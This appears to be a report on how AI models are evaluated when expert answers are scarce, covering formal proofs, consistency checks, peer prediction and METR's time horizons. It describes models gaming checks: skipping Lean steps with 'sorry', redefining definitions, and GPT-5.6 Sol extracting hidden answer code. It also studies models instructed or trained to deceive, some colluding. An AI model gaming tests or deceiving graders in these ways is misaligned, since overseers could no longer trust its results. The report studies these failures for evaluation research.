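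Researchers can reasonably disagree about how well the Go results generalize to other systems. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go programs should be easy to protect because the game has fixed rules and few possible moves, and the programs play far above human level, so open-ended systems will probably be harder to protect. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Either way, a high average score is poor evidence of how a system will perform against someone looking for its weaknesses.

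Chess and Go ratings depend on an agreed final result, which most other work lacks. Fishtest can replay the same opening thousands of times and get an undisputed result within a minute. A company can't make the same hiring decision twice under identical conditions, and its managers may still disagree years later about whether it was a good one. Someone has to judge two models' advice on that decision to compare them, and the ranking can be no more reliable than those judgments.

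## Can a test check answers that no expert has worked out?

A test can check answers that no expert has worked out if the evaluator starts with an answer and builds the question from it, or if a solution is much easier to check than to find. Labeling then takes little expert time, even when the model is better than every expert. But questions built from their answers may not resemble real work, and unsolved problems can be so hard that most models score zero.

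### Items built around their answers

A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. An evaluator who picks the primes and gives a model only their product therefore knows the answer to a question that no human expert could work out. Similarly, an evaluator who changes one line of a working program so that it fails already knows where the bug is.

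*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test programs that look for mistakes in multi-agent systems, where several language models divide up a task and send each other messages. Labelling those mistakes by hand would require reading every message. The researchers instead built "escape rooms" out of small tasks with known answers, in which the answer to one task is often needed for the next. The software stores the correct value for each step, so it can mark every step right or wrong. The researchers collected 5,200 labelled records of five models working in 200 rooms, and they can label a new model's records automatically.

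Labelling each step also reveals mistakes that a check of the final answer would miss. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of the failed steps were in puzzles that it still solved.

It is less clear how well success in an escape room predicts success at other work. Even the designers' difficulty levels were unreliable. "Extreme" rooms have more puzzles than "hard" ones, and the puzzles are linked in more complicated ways, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19% of the extreme rooms and 11% of the hard ones. Many of the maths and coding tasks also came from existing tests, so any errors in those tests' answer keys carry over into the new labels.

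If a model reports a bug other than the ones the evaluator planted, an expert has to decide whether it is a false alarm or a real bug that everyone had missed. A model could also be excellent at finding planted bugs and still miss the ones programmers make by accident.

Researchers can also test a model on a simulated population. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, built a small statistical model of how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be shared out. Nobody has an answer key for people's values, so he simulated a population with hidden moral types and generated 104 million responses from it. The model passed all sixteen checks he had specified in advance, including ranking the ethical criteria in exactly the order he had built into the simulation, though he concedes that two of the checks are weaker than their titles suggest. The result shows that, given millions of sessions, the model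 can recover the values of people who behave like the simulated ones. He has not yet trained it on real data. Real people may behave differently, and the real study will be far smaller.

### Unsolved problems with a checking program

The answer to some unsolved problems is an object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a graph or polynomial with certain properties. Epoch AI's Open Problems is a set of 50 such problems, each with a program that checks answers. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the institute runs each model on each problem four times and adds a solution to its headline results only after a mathematician confirms it. Experts therefore read only the few solutions that the program accepts.

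Checking programs can be wrong, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions. HorizonMath, a similar test with 101 problems, accepts some formulas if they match a known number to many decimal places, which is strong evidence but not proof. A model could cheat by writing out the number instead of a formula, so HorizonMath uses an AI judge to catch such answers.

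Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A program can confirm that an object has the right properties, but if no such object exists, no model can pass. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its 50 problems have no solution of the required kind. As models improve, these problems make up a larger share of their failures, so evaluators learn less from each failure. If ten problems have no solution, a model that solves 20 of the other 40 fails on 30, a third of which were impossible. A model that solves 36 fails on 14, ten of which were impossible.

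Most unsolved questions have no program that can check their answers. UQ, a test that researchers at Stanford University published in 2025, uses 500 questions that had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The questions range from mathematics to history and science fiction. AI judges screen the models' answers, and people then check the ones that pass. When the test came out, the best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions. The model's accuracy may differ from this figure, because the judges can pass wrong answers and reject right ones, which people then never check. Some of the questions may also have gone unanswered because few people cared about them, rather than because they were hard.

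### What a formal proof guarantees

Solving most open problems in mathematics means proving a general statement, not finding an object. A checker such as Lean can check these proofs. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Someone first has to write it in Lean's language: for all whole numbers a and b, if a = 2k for some whole number k and b = 2m for some whole number m, then a + b = 2n for some whole number n. The model then supplies a proof, which here means choosing n = k + m and showing that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Lean expands this into elementary steps, and its kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. This prevents disputes over incomplete proofs like those among First Proof's referees.

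A model may cheat, so the evaluator also needs to check the proof's assumptions and definitions. Lean lets authors skip a step by writing "sorry", which adds the missing step as an assumption. A model could also redefine "even" so that every number is even. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator accepts a proof only if its statement, and every definition the statement depends on, is identical to a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

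An accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the checking software has a bug. A person still has to check the statement, and Lean's conventions make it easy to get wrong. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because the result can't be negative. Someone who writes "a − b + b = a" for natural numbers probably has a true statement in mind, but Lean would accept a disproof, since 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5, not 3.

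The original problem can also be ambiguous. One of Erdős's problems concerns the density of a set (roughly, the share of whole numbers it contains), which mathematicians define in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an earlier AI system disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density. The question is still open for lower density.

Of the formal statements for the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős's problems, reviewed them. Epoch AI says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff are not Lean experts, that errors may remain, and that it is looking for more reviewers. Still, reviewers only have to check each statement once, however many models and proofs Epoch AI later tests.

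### What FrontierMath Erdős measured

Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Its other 66 attempts reached the $300 limit.

Adamczewski and Bloom excluded a third solution after recalculating its cost as $405, which was over the $300 budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices during the test, so Epoch AI's software had used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. The solution disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931 about sets of whole numbers such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection has a different sum. He conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The cost correction is imperfect, because Astra was told that it had $140 left when it had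 already spent $300, and it might have worked differently with the correct figure.

Epoch AI also let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 conjectures and cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. It solved two of the five every time, one in two of four attempts, and the other two in one of three attempts each. If those rates are about right, a single attempt at each of the five with similar budgets would most likely solve three, but could solve anywhere from two to five.

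A model can fail this test for several reasons. In principle, a conjecture could be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, although a false conjecture is still solvable because a disproof counts too. More often, the model probably didn't find an argument, or found one but couldn't finish translating it into Lean for $300. The translation can be very long. In Epoch AI's example, an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

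An evaluator could partly separate the two abilities with a test like Lean's own leaderboard, which mostly uses hard problems that people have already solved. A model that can formalise known proofs of similar length but fails on the Erdős problems probably lacks the mathematical ideas to solve them.

By 29 October 2026, the results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's test listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. At least twelve of the problems that Astra had failed to solve were therefore solvable.

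The successes are too few to measure success rates precisely. If we treat the 68 conjectures as a random sample of similar problems, the Wilson interval for Astra's success rate, based on its two successes, is about 1% to 10%. By the rule of three, the four models that solved nothing could each have a true success rate of up to about 4%, which is higher than Astra's measured 3%. Astra's two-problem lead could easily be luck, because a statistically significant lead over a rival would again require at least six problems that only Astra solved.

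The conjectures are also related. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so a single insight might settle several of them. Another three give different values (5, 6 and 7) for the smallest number of colours that solves a famous colouring problem. A proof of any one would disprove the other two, so one discovery could raise a model's score from 3% to 7%.

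The test will also shrink, because later models may learn published solutions in training. Epoch AI plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. That keeps the comparison fair, but the easiest problems will tend to go first, and most models may again score zero on those that remain.

### More proofs than people can review

OpenAI turned to open problems after its models saturated its existing mathematics tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. These form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing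 AI progress in mathematics*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

At First Proof's rate of about 12 hours per proof, reviewing only the main result in each family would take nearly 4,500 expert hours.

Lean could remove much of this work. For the 42% of main results (roughly 156) that have a formal proof, experts need to check only the statements. If each statement takes half an hour, which is a guess, they would need 78 hours, compared with almost 1,900 to referee the proofs. They would still have to judge whether each result is new and important, which Lean can't do.

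OpenAI concedes that some of the results without a formal proof could contain errors. It promises to fix any errors quickly and to keep the earlier versions public. It had been more careful in August, when it released the 249-page *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Staff helped to formalise the proofs in that document, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

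The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew within a day all failed because of one sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but the overall error rate is unknown because nobody had reviewed most of the others.

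Other early reactions are weaker evidence about correctness. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article by Melissa Lee, whose senior colleague found one manuscript so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a journal referee, though a proof that is hard to follow can still be correct. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results, and the reply described it as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence too, because GPT-5.6 Sol is probably worse at mathematics than the model that produced the result.

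The release therefore gives only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, and every formal statement means what it should, the 156 formally proved results imply a rate of at least about 4%. If all the other published results are also correct, the rate is about 9%, not counting any solutions OpenAI chose not to publish. The formally proved results are no guide to how reliable the rest are, because a wrong proof can't be formalised and so is always among the unchecked ones.

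Experts could narrow the range by refereeing a random sample. Reviewing 50 of the roughly 216 results that lack a formal proof would take about 600 hours and, at $70 an hour, cost $42,000. If 90% of the sample were correct, the estimate for the whole group would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Mathematicians would then know roughly how many of the unreviewed results were correct, but not which ones.

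## What can be learned when no answer can be checked?

When no expert or program can check a model's answers and no event has settled them, an evaluator can still prove that some are wrong, and can sometimes get a reasonable idea of which of two models is better. Estimating accuracy from this evidence requires an assumption, which the evaluator can test only on questions with known answers.

### Looking for contradictions

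Fluri and colleagues base each consistency check on a rule that holds whatever the true answers are. If questions x₁, x₂, … are related in some way P, then their true answers y₁, y₂, … must be related in some way Q. The evaluator finds questions related by P and tests whether the model's answers are related by Q. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check can't show which.

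A chess rating measures performance over whole games, but a consistency check can find a mistake in a single position. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues gave Leela Chess Zero 200,000 such positions in several orientations. Leela scores a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its scores for the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. When two scores differ by more than 0.5, even an amateur who could never beat Leela can tell that at least one of them is badly wrong.

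Eight times as much search reduced the number of these failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 but did not eliminate them. The number found also depends on how positions are chosen, since a program that deliberately looked for bad positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

People can disagree about the right legal decision and still agree that some pairs of decisions can't both be right. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail at first but not when the record was worse. They also tested a model that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. When they reworded the fact this model weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its findings of no violation.

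The number of contradictions sets a minimum for the number of mistakes. Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions along with their opposites, and contradicts itself on 10% of the pairs. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 5% of all the answers are wrong. There is no corresponding maximum, because a model that got every question and its opposite wrong would never contradict itself.

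### Do consistent models forecast better?

Forecasting allows researchers to compare consistency with accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models on ten kinds of consistency check. They measured each contradiction by the profit a gambler could make from it. If a model gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning a presidential election, a gambler who bets against both at those odds makes money whoever wins.

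Even OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, often contradicted itself. On more than half of the pairs made up of a question and its opposite, its forecasts were at least as inconsistent as two probabilities that add up to 110%.

The most informative check used conditional forecasts. The chance that a government falls, multiplied by the chance that taxes rise if it does, should equal the chance that both happen. Failures on this check correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The correlations for a simpler check, which compared a question with its opposite, were 0.60 and −0.36.

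For all ten checks combined, the correlations with forecasting error were 0.62 and 0.49. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also correlated with forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may exist because better models are better at most things, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. A second way of measuring the contradictions gave higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

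Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall within various ranges. In one case, a model gave 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for either, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. The least consistent model was about 100 times as inconsistent as the most consistent one. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91.

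Consistency also separated the models more clearly than accuracy did, with statistically significant differences between 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for accuracy. This is partly because chance affects whether a forecast comes true, but not whether two forecasts contradict each other. But the extra precision is only useful if consistency keeps tracking accuracy, which isn't guaranteed. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

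Removing contradictions doesn't reliably produce better forecasts either. Suppose a model gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite a 30% chance. Lowering both by ten points makes them add up to 100%. This improves the total Brier score for the two forecasts whether the event happens (from 0.10 to 0.08) or not (from 1.30 to 1.28). But if the event happens, the first forecast's own score worsens from 0.01 to 0.04. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that simple repairs can improve one forecast at another's expense in this way. When Paleka and colleagues repaired GPT-4o mini's forecasts, they found no reliable gain in accuracy, or in consistency on other kinds of check.

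Training a model for accuracy may improve its consistency more than training it for consistency improves its accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced contradictions, even though the researchers had not trained for consistency. A developer who rewarded only consistency might get a model that assigns 50% to everything, which passes several of the consistency checks.

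Consistency checks are therefore most useful as an early warning. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 of them on questions that will resolve by 2028, so evaluators can already find forecasters that contradict themselves badly, though a forecaster that passes every check may still be wrong.

### Experts who can only rule an answer out

Sometimes no single expert can answer a question, but several experts can each rule something out. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial labels.

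Each question has K possible answers, each covered by a different specialist. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in their field. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator has a full label; if not, the evaluator has a partial label, which rules out one option.

Let A be the model's accuracy. When the model is right, its answer can't match the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these, so the two match with probability 1 / (K − 1). The share of the model's answers that match the ruled-out option is therefore

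m = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and rearranging this gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × m

If a model picks the ruled-out option on 20 of 300 four-option questions, m is 6.7% and the estimated accuracy is 80%.

A partial label contains less information than a full one. With n partial labels, the variance of the estimate is (K − 1)² × m(1 − m) / n, compared with A(1 − A) / n for n full labels. Replacing one full label without losing precision therefore takes

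1 + (K − 2) / A partial labels

When there are four options and the model is 80% accurate, one full label is worth 3.5 partial ones. The number is far higher when there are many options and the model is weak. Yin and colleagues had a model sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, which it did correctly about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, one full label is worth 71 partial ones.

Specialists who say yes provide full labels, which reduce the number of questions an evaluator has to ask. For a model that is right 90% of the time on four-option questions, estimating its accuracy to within 3 points takes 384 full labels or about 1,240 partial ones. A quarter of the specialists will say yes, so using both kinds of label lowers the number of questions from about 1,240 to about 800.

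An evaluator testing only one model could do better by asking the specialist responsible for the option the model chose. That specialist would be able to say whether the model was right, so 384 questions would be enough. Choosing specialists at random is useful when several models take the same test, because the labels don't depend on any model's answers.

The formula works only if the ruled-out option is chosen at random. If specialists could choose which options to reject, they would probably pick the most obviously wrong ones. Good models rarely choose those, so there would be few matches and the estimated accuracy would be too high. Specialists' mistakes make the estimate too low. If they rule out the right answer on 2% of four-option questions, a model with 80% accuracy will appear to have only about 76%, because the formula multiplies each false match by three.

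Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists in their experiments by generating partial labels from the answer keys of existing tests, so the labels contained no specialist mistakes. On questions from medical licensing exams, samples of 300 partial labels produced an average accuracy estimate of 92.7% for GPT-5 nano, the same as its score against the full key. That supports the mathematics, but it doesn't show how reliably real specialists can rule options out, especially where their fields overlap. The method also requires a fixed list of options, so it can't assess a proof or a treatment plan unless someone first turns it into a multiple-choice question.

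### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

If no expert can rule anything out, an evaluator can still compare the models' answers with each other. *Peer prediction* is a method for getting honest reports from people when nobody can check what they say. It rewards people whose answers help predict others' answers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, often a much smaller one, acts as the predictor. The predictor estimates how likely model T was to give the answer it gave, first without help and then after reading model S's answer. Model S then scores

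log P(T's answer, given S's answer) − log P(T's answer)

If S's answer raises the predictor's estimate from 10% to 40%, S scores log 4, or about 1.4. If it lowers the estimate to 5%, S scores about −0.7. Every model plays both roles, and its final score is its average score as S.

The method relies on the fact that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who gets it wrong can't work out the right solution. A good answer should therefore help predict both good and bad answers.

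Qiu and colleagues tested this on 37,079 questions with models of 135 million to 405 billion parameters (weights). They used the answer keys only to check the results. When three sizes of Llama 3.1 answered the questions, the larger models generally scored higher, even though the predictor was smaller than all of them.

Qiu and colleagues also compared honest models with models instructed to deceive. An AI judge did worse than chance at telling them apart when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the predictor's size, and it generally worked better as the gap grew. The researchers explain that a weak predictor can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the answer it is shown, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then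 retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, even with a 135-million-parameter predictor.

The scores are much less informative in some subjects than in others. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The choice of predictor also matters. In one test on individual answers, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter predictor but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones with the larger predictor. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several predictors on tasks with known answers and keeping the best, which requires some gold labels.

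The claim that peer prediction resists deception comes from a theorem in game theory that no model can raise its expected score by lying if all the others are honest. The theorem assumes that the models and the predictor start with the same expectations about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for models with different expectations, provided the pool of models and predictors is large and representative.

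The theorem covers deception by one model, but not by several together. In tests with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones when at least two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The theorem also assumes that models try to maximise their scores. Models not trained to do this have no such incentive, so the evidence for them comes only from the experiments.

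An honest answer can also be wrong. If most models have learned the same misconception from the same web pages, a model that repeats it may predict the others' answers better than one that answers correctly. Like chess ratings, the scores are only relative, so they don't show how often even the best model is right.

### Rehearsals with hidden answers

Researchers can test a method of checking models by having people who don't know the answers use it, then having experts who do know them grade the results. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 and called it *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, the non-expert supervises the model using the method under test, and the researchers measure how far the result falls short of what expert supervision would have achieved.

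In an early test by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who could chat with a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many people may have done better simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

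A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without having to judge an unfamiliar answer. If the person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, together they score 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. The gain over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

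Recchia and colleagues then ran their own study with 192 people, using questions that non-specialists would find difficult and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading these arguments made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second study, people researched the model's claims online and became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones.

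These methods were deliberately simple, and more elaborate ones might do better. Any new method has to beat the score people would get by accepting every answer, which was 75% here and would be much higher with a better model. Even if a method did beat it, the result would show only that the method works on questions experts can answer.

### From questions with answers to questions without

An evaluator who uses any of these methods on questions nobody can answer has to assume that what works on easier questions still works on harder ones.

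Some results support this assumption. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They report that this ability carried over to new subjects, for example from science to mathematics, and to new levels of difficulty. If it also carried over to questions beyond human ability, an evaluator could estimate a model's accuracy on them by averaging its predictions. But Lang and colleagues could check the predictions on new questions only because those questions also had known answers.

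In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) set out to make such methods fail. They trained a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then used it to judge solutions to school maths problems. Some tests added a distraction, such as a character who agrees with one of the solutions, or extra exclamation marks. Others used training examples that were nearly all correct, or included political claims that have no right answer. None of the methods they tried, including several that use no labels, worked reliably on any of these challenges.

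A method can also fail because the model has no information about the evaluator's criteria. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The researchers' method, which gets its labels from the model itself, failed because no model could have predicted that preference. They could detect the failure because they had set the correct answers themselves.

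Canavan and colleagues also scored every method against held-back correct answers, and they note that no such answers would exist for tasks beyond human ability. Suppose a method's estimate of a model's accuracy is off by one point on undergraduate problems, two on doctoral problems and three on research problems that experts can grade. On problems that nobody can grade, the estimate might be off by four points or by forty. An evaluator could measure that error only with the correct answers to those problems, and with those answers the estimate would be unnecessary.

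Buying more labels for the easier problems would give more precise estimates of the first three errors but would not reveal the fourth. The usual margins of error don't cover the fourth either, because the sample excludes the problems nobody can grade.

Evaluators can still test their methods on questions with known answers. They can hide the answers to the hardest of these, estimate the model's accuracy on them from easier questions, and then compare the estimate with the hidden answers. They can also use questions that people judge badly but whose answers are known another way, as when someone has planted bugs in a program. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task on which five human annotators were only 60% accurate, well below the models' accuracy, and the researchers could measure this because they had the correct labels.

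A third option is to record predictions about a model's answers to open problems and check the predictions as the problems are solved. That would test the assumption on some of the questions that matter. But easier problems tend to be solved first, so a good record on those would still leave doubt about predictions on the hardest ones.

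## How do developers and evaluators plan around scarce labels?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can determine how well it does the hardest work. They and outside evaluators therefore often replace expert verdicts with measures that are easier to collect, such as how long a task takes a person or how much it would cost in wages to get the same improvement from people. When these measures no longer suffice, they combine staff opinion, internal data and outside reviews into a best guess.

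### Timing people instead of grading answers

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a human expert would need for a task on which the model succeeds half the time. Experts do the tasks so that METR can use their working time as the label for how hard each task is. Programs can check the results, so METR mostly doesn't need experts to grade answers.

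METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the contractors as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the researchers recorded the sessions and paid bonuses for success and speed. Of 558 attempts, 286 succeeded. The researchers estimated times for tasks that nobody completed.

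The current suite, which METR (2026) released in January, has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. METR didn't explain why in the announcement. Cost alone doesn't seem to be the reason. Timing people on the other 26 would take about 1,200 hours of work, or $84,000 at $70 an hour, if each task took eight hours and needed three successful attempts, and people succeeded as often as in the original study. METR (2025) was seeking about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. It may be harder to find professionals who will spend whole days on a test they might fail than to pay them.

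Timing much longer tasks would be expensive, however. By the same calculation, one task that takes a month of full-time work (160 hours) would cost about $66,000 to time, and 30 would cost about $2 million.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post that nobody has formally reviewed, found that rough human timings have little effect on the trend. Allowing for uncertainty in those timings widened the horizons' margins of error by 14% and changed their estimated doubling time by less than 10%. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the trend.

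Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI, and more accurate timings would not change this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

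### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β (beta) controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve 67% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon should solve 80%. With 31 such tasks, each score would have a standard error of seven or eight points, so luck could easily hide the difference. One-hour tasks are even less help, because the two models would solve 94% and 97% of them.

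Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks, the use of guessed human completion times, and models' ability to do nearly everything in the suite. METR runs each model six times on every task, but this only reduces noise on the tasks it already has. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

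Cheating can make a measurement unreliable even when there are enough tasks. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Software flags suspicious runs and several people review them, so even a test that a program can grade needs some human judgments.

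METR said in January that it was working on harder evaluations. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes how it helped Epoch AI build MirrorCode, in which AI agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and gave agents eight open-ended challenges. Agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

METR published a larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that require judgment. In one of these, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered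 none useful. Longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but experts must again grade every answer to tasks like this one.

People who have started using AI can also become unavailable for comparison. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February explains that its experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers had become unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because the experiment might have required them to work without AI. The experiment therefore probably underestimated the speedup, and recruiting more programmers in the same way wouldn't have corrected this.

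### Comparing what people and AI spend

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a task. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. This measure avoids grading by using tasks where improvement can be measured directly.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that cutting it by a further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for model use and computing, and had them start from a record set in March.

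The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved real gains of about 1.5% and 1%, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR ran the solutions again. An agent that tries hundreds of variations and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was fast only by luck. Repeated runs can correct this without an expert because the labels are measured times.

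METR still needed people to estimate the human side of the comparison. The $2,500 figure comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI judge's estimates from the submitted code. The judge estimated that one contribution took about seven hours, but its author remembered spending 40, mostly on reading and experimenting. This difference matters because the result is sensitive to the human cost. The horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if a 1% gain takes $1,000 of human work, and rises to $14,400 if it takes $10,000.

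Timing a run also doesn't show whether a speed-up comes from a useful improvement or a trick. The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' ideas and judged about 70% of them good enough to include. He rejected others as brittle, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target. The accepted ideas accounted for roughly 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5.

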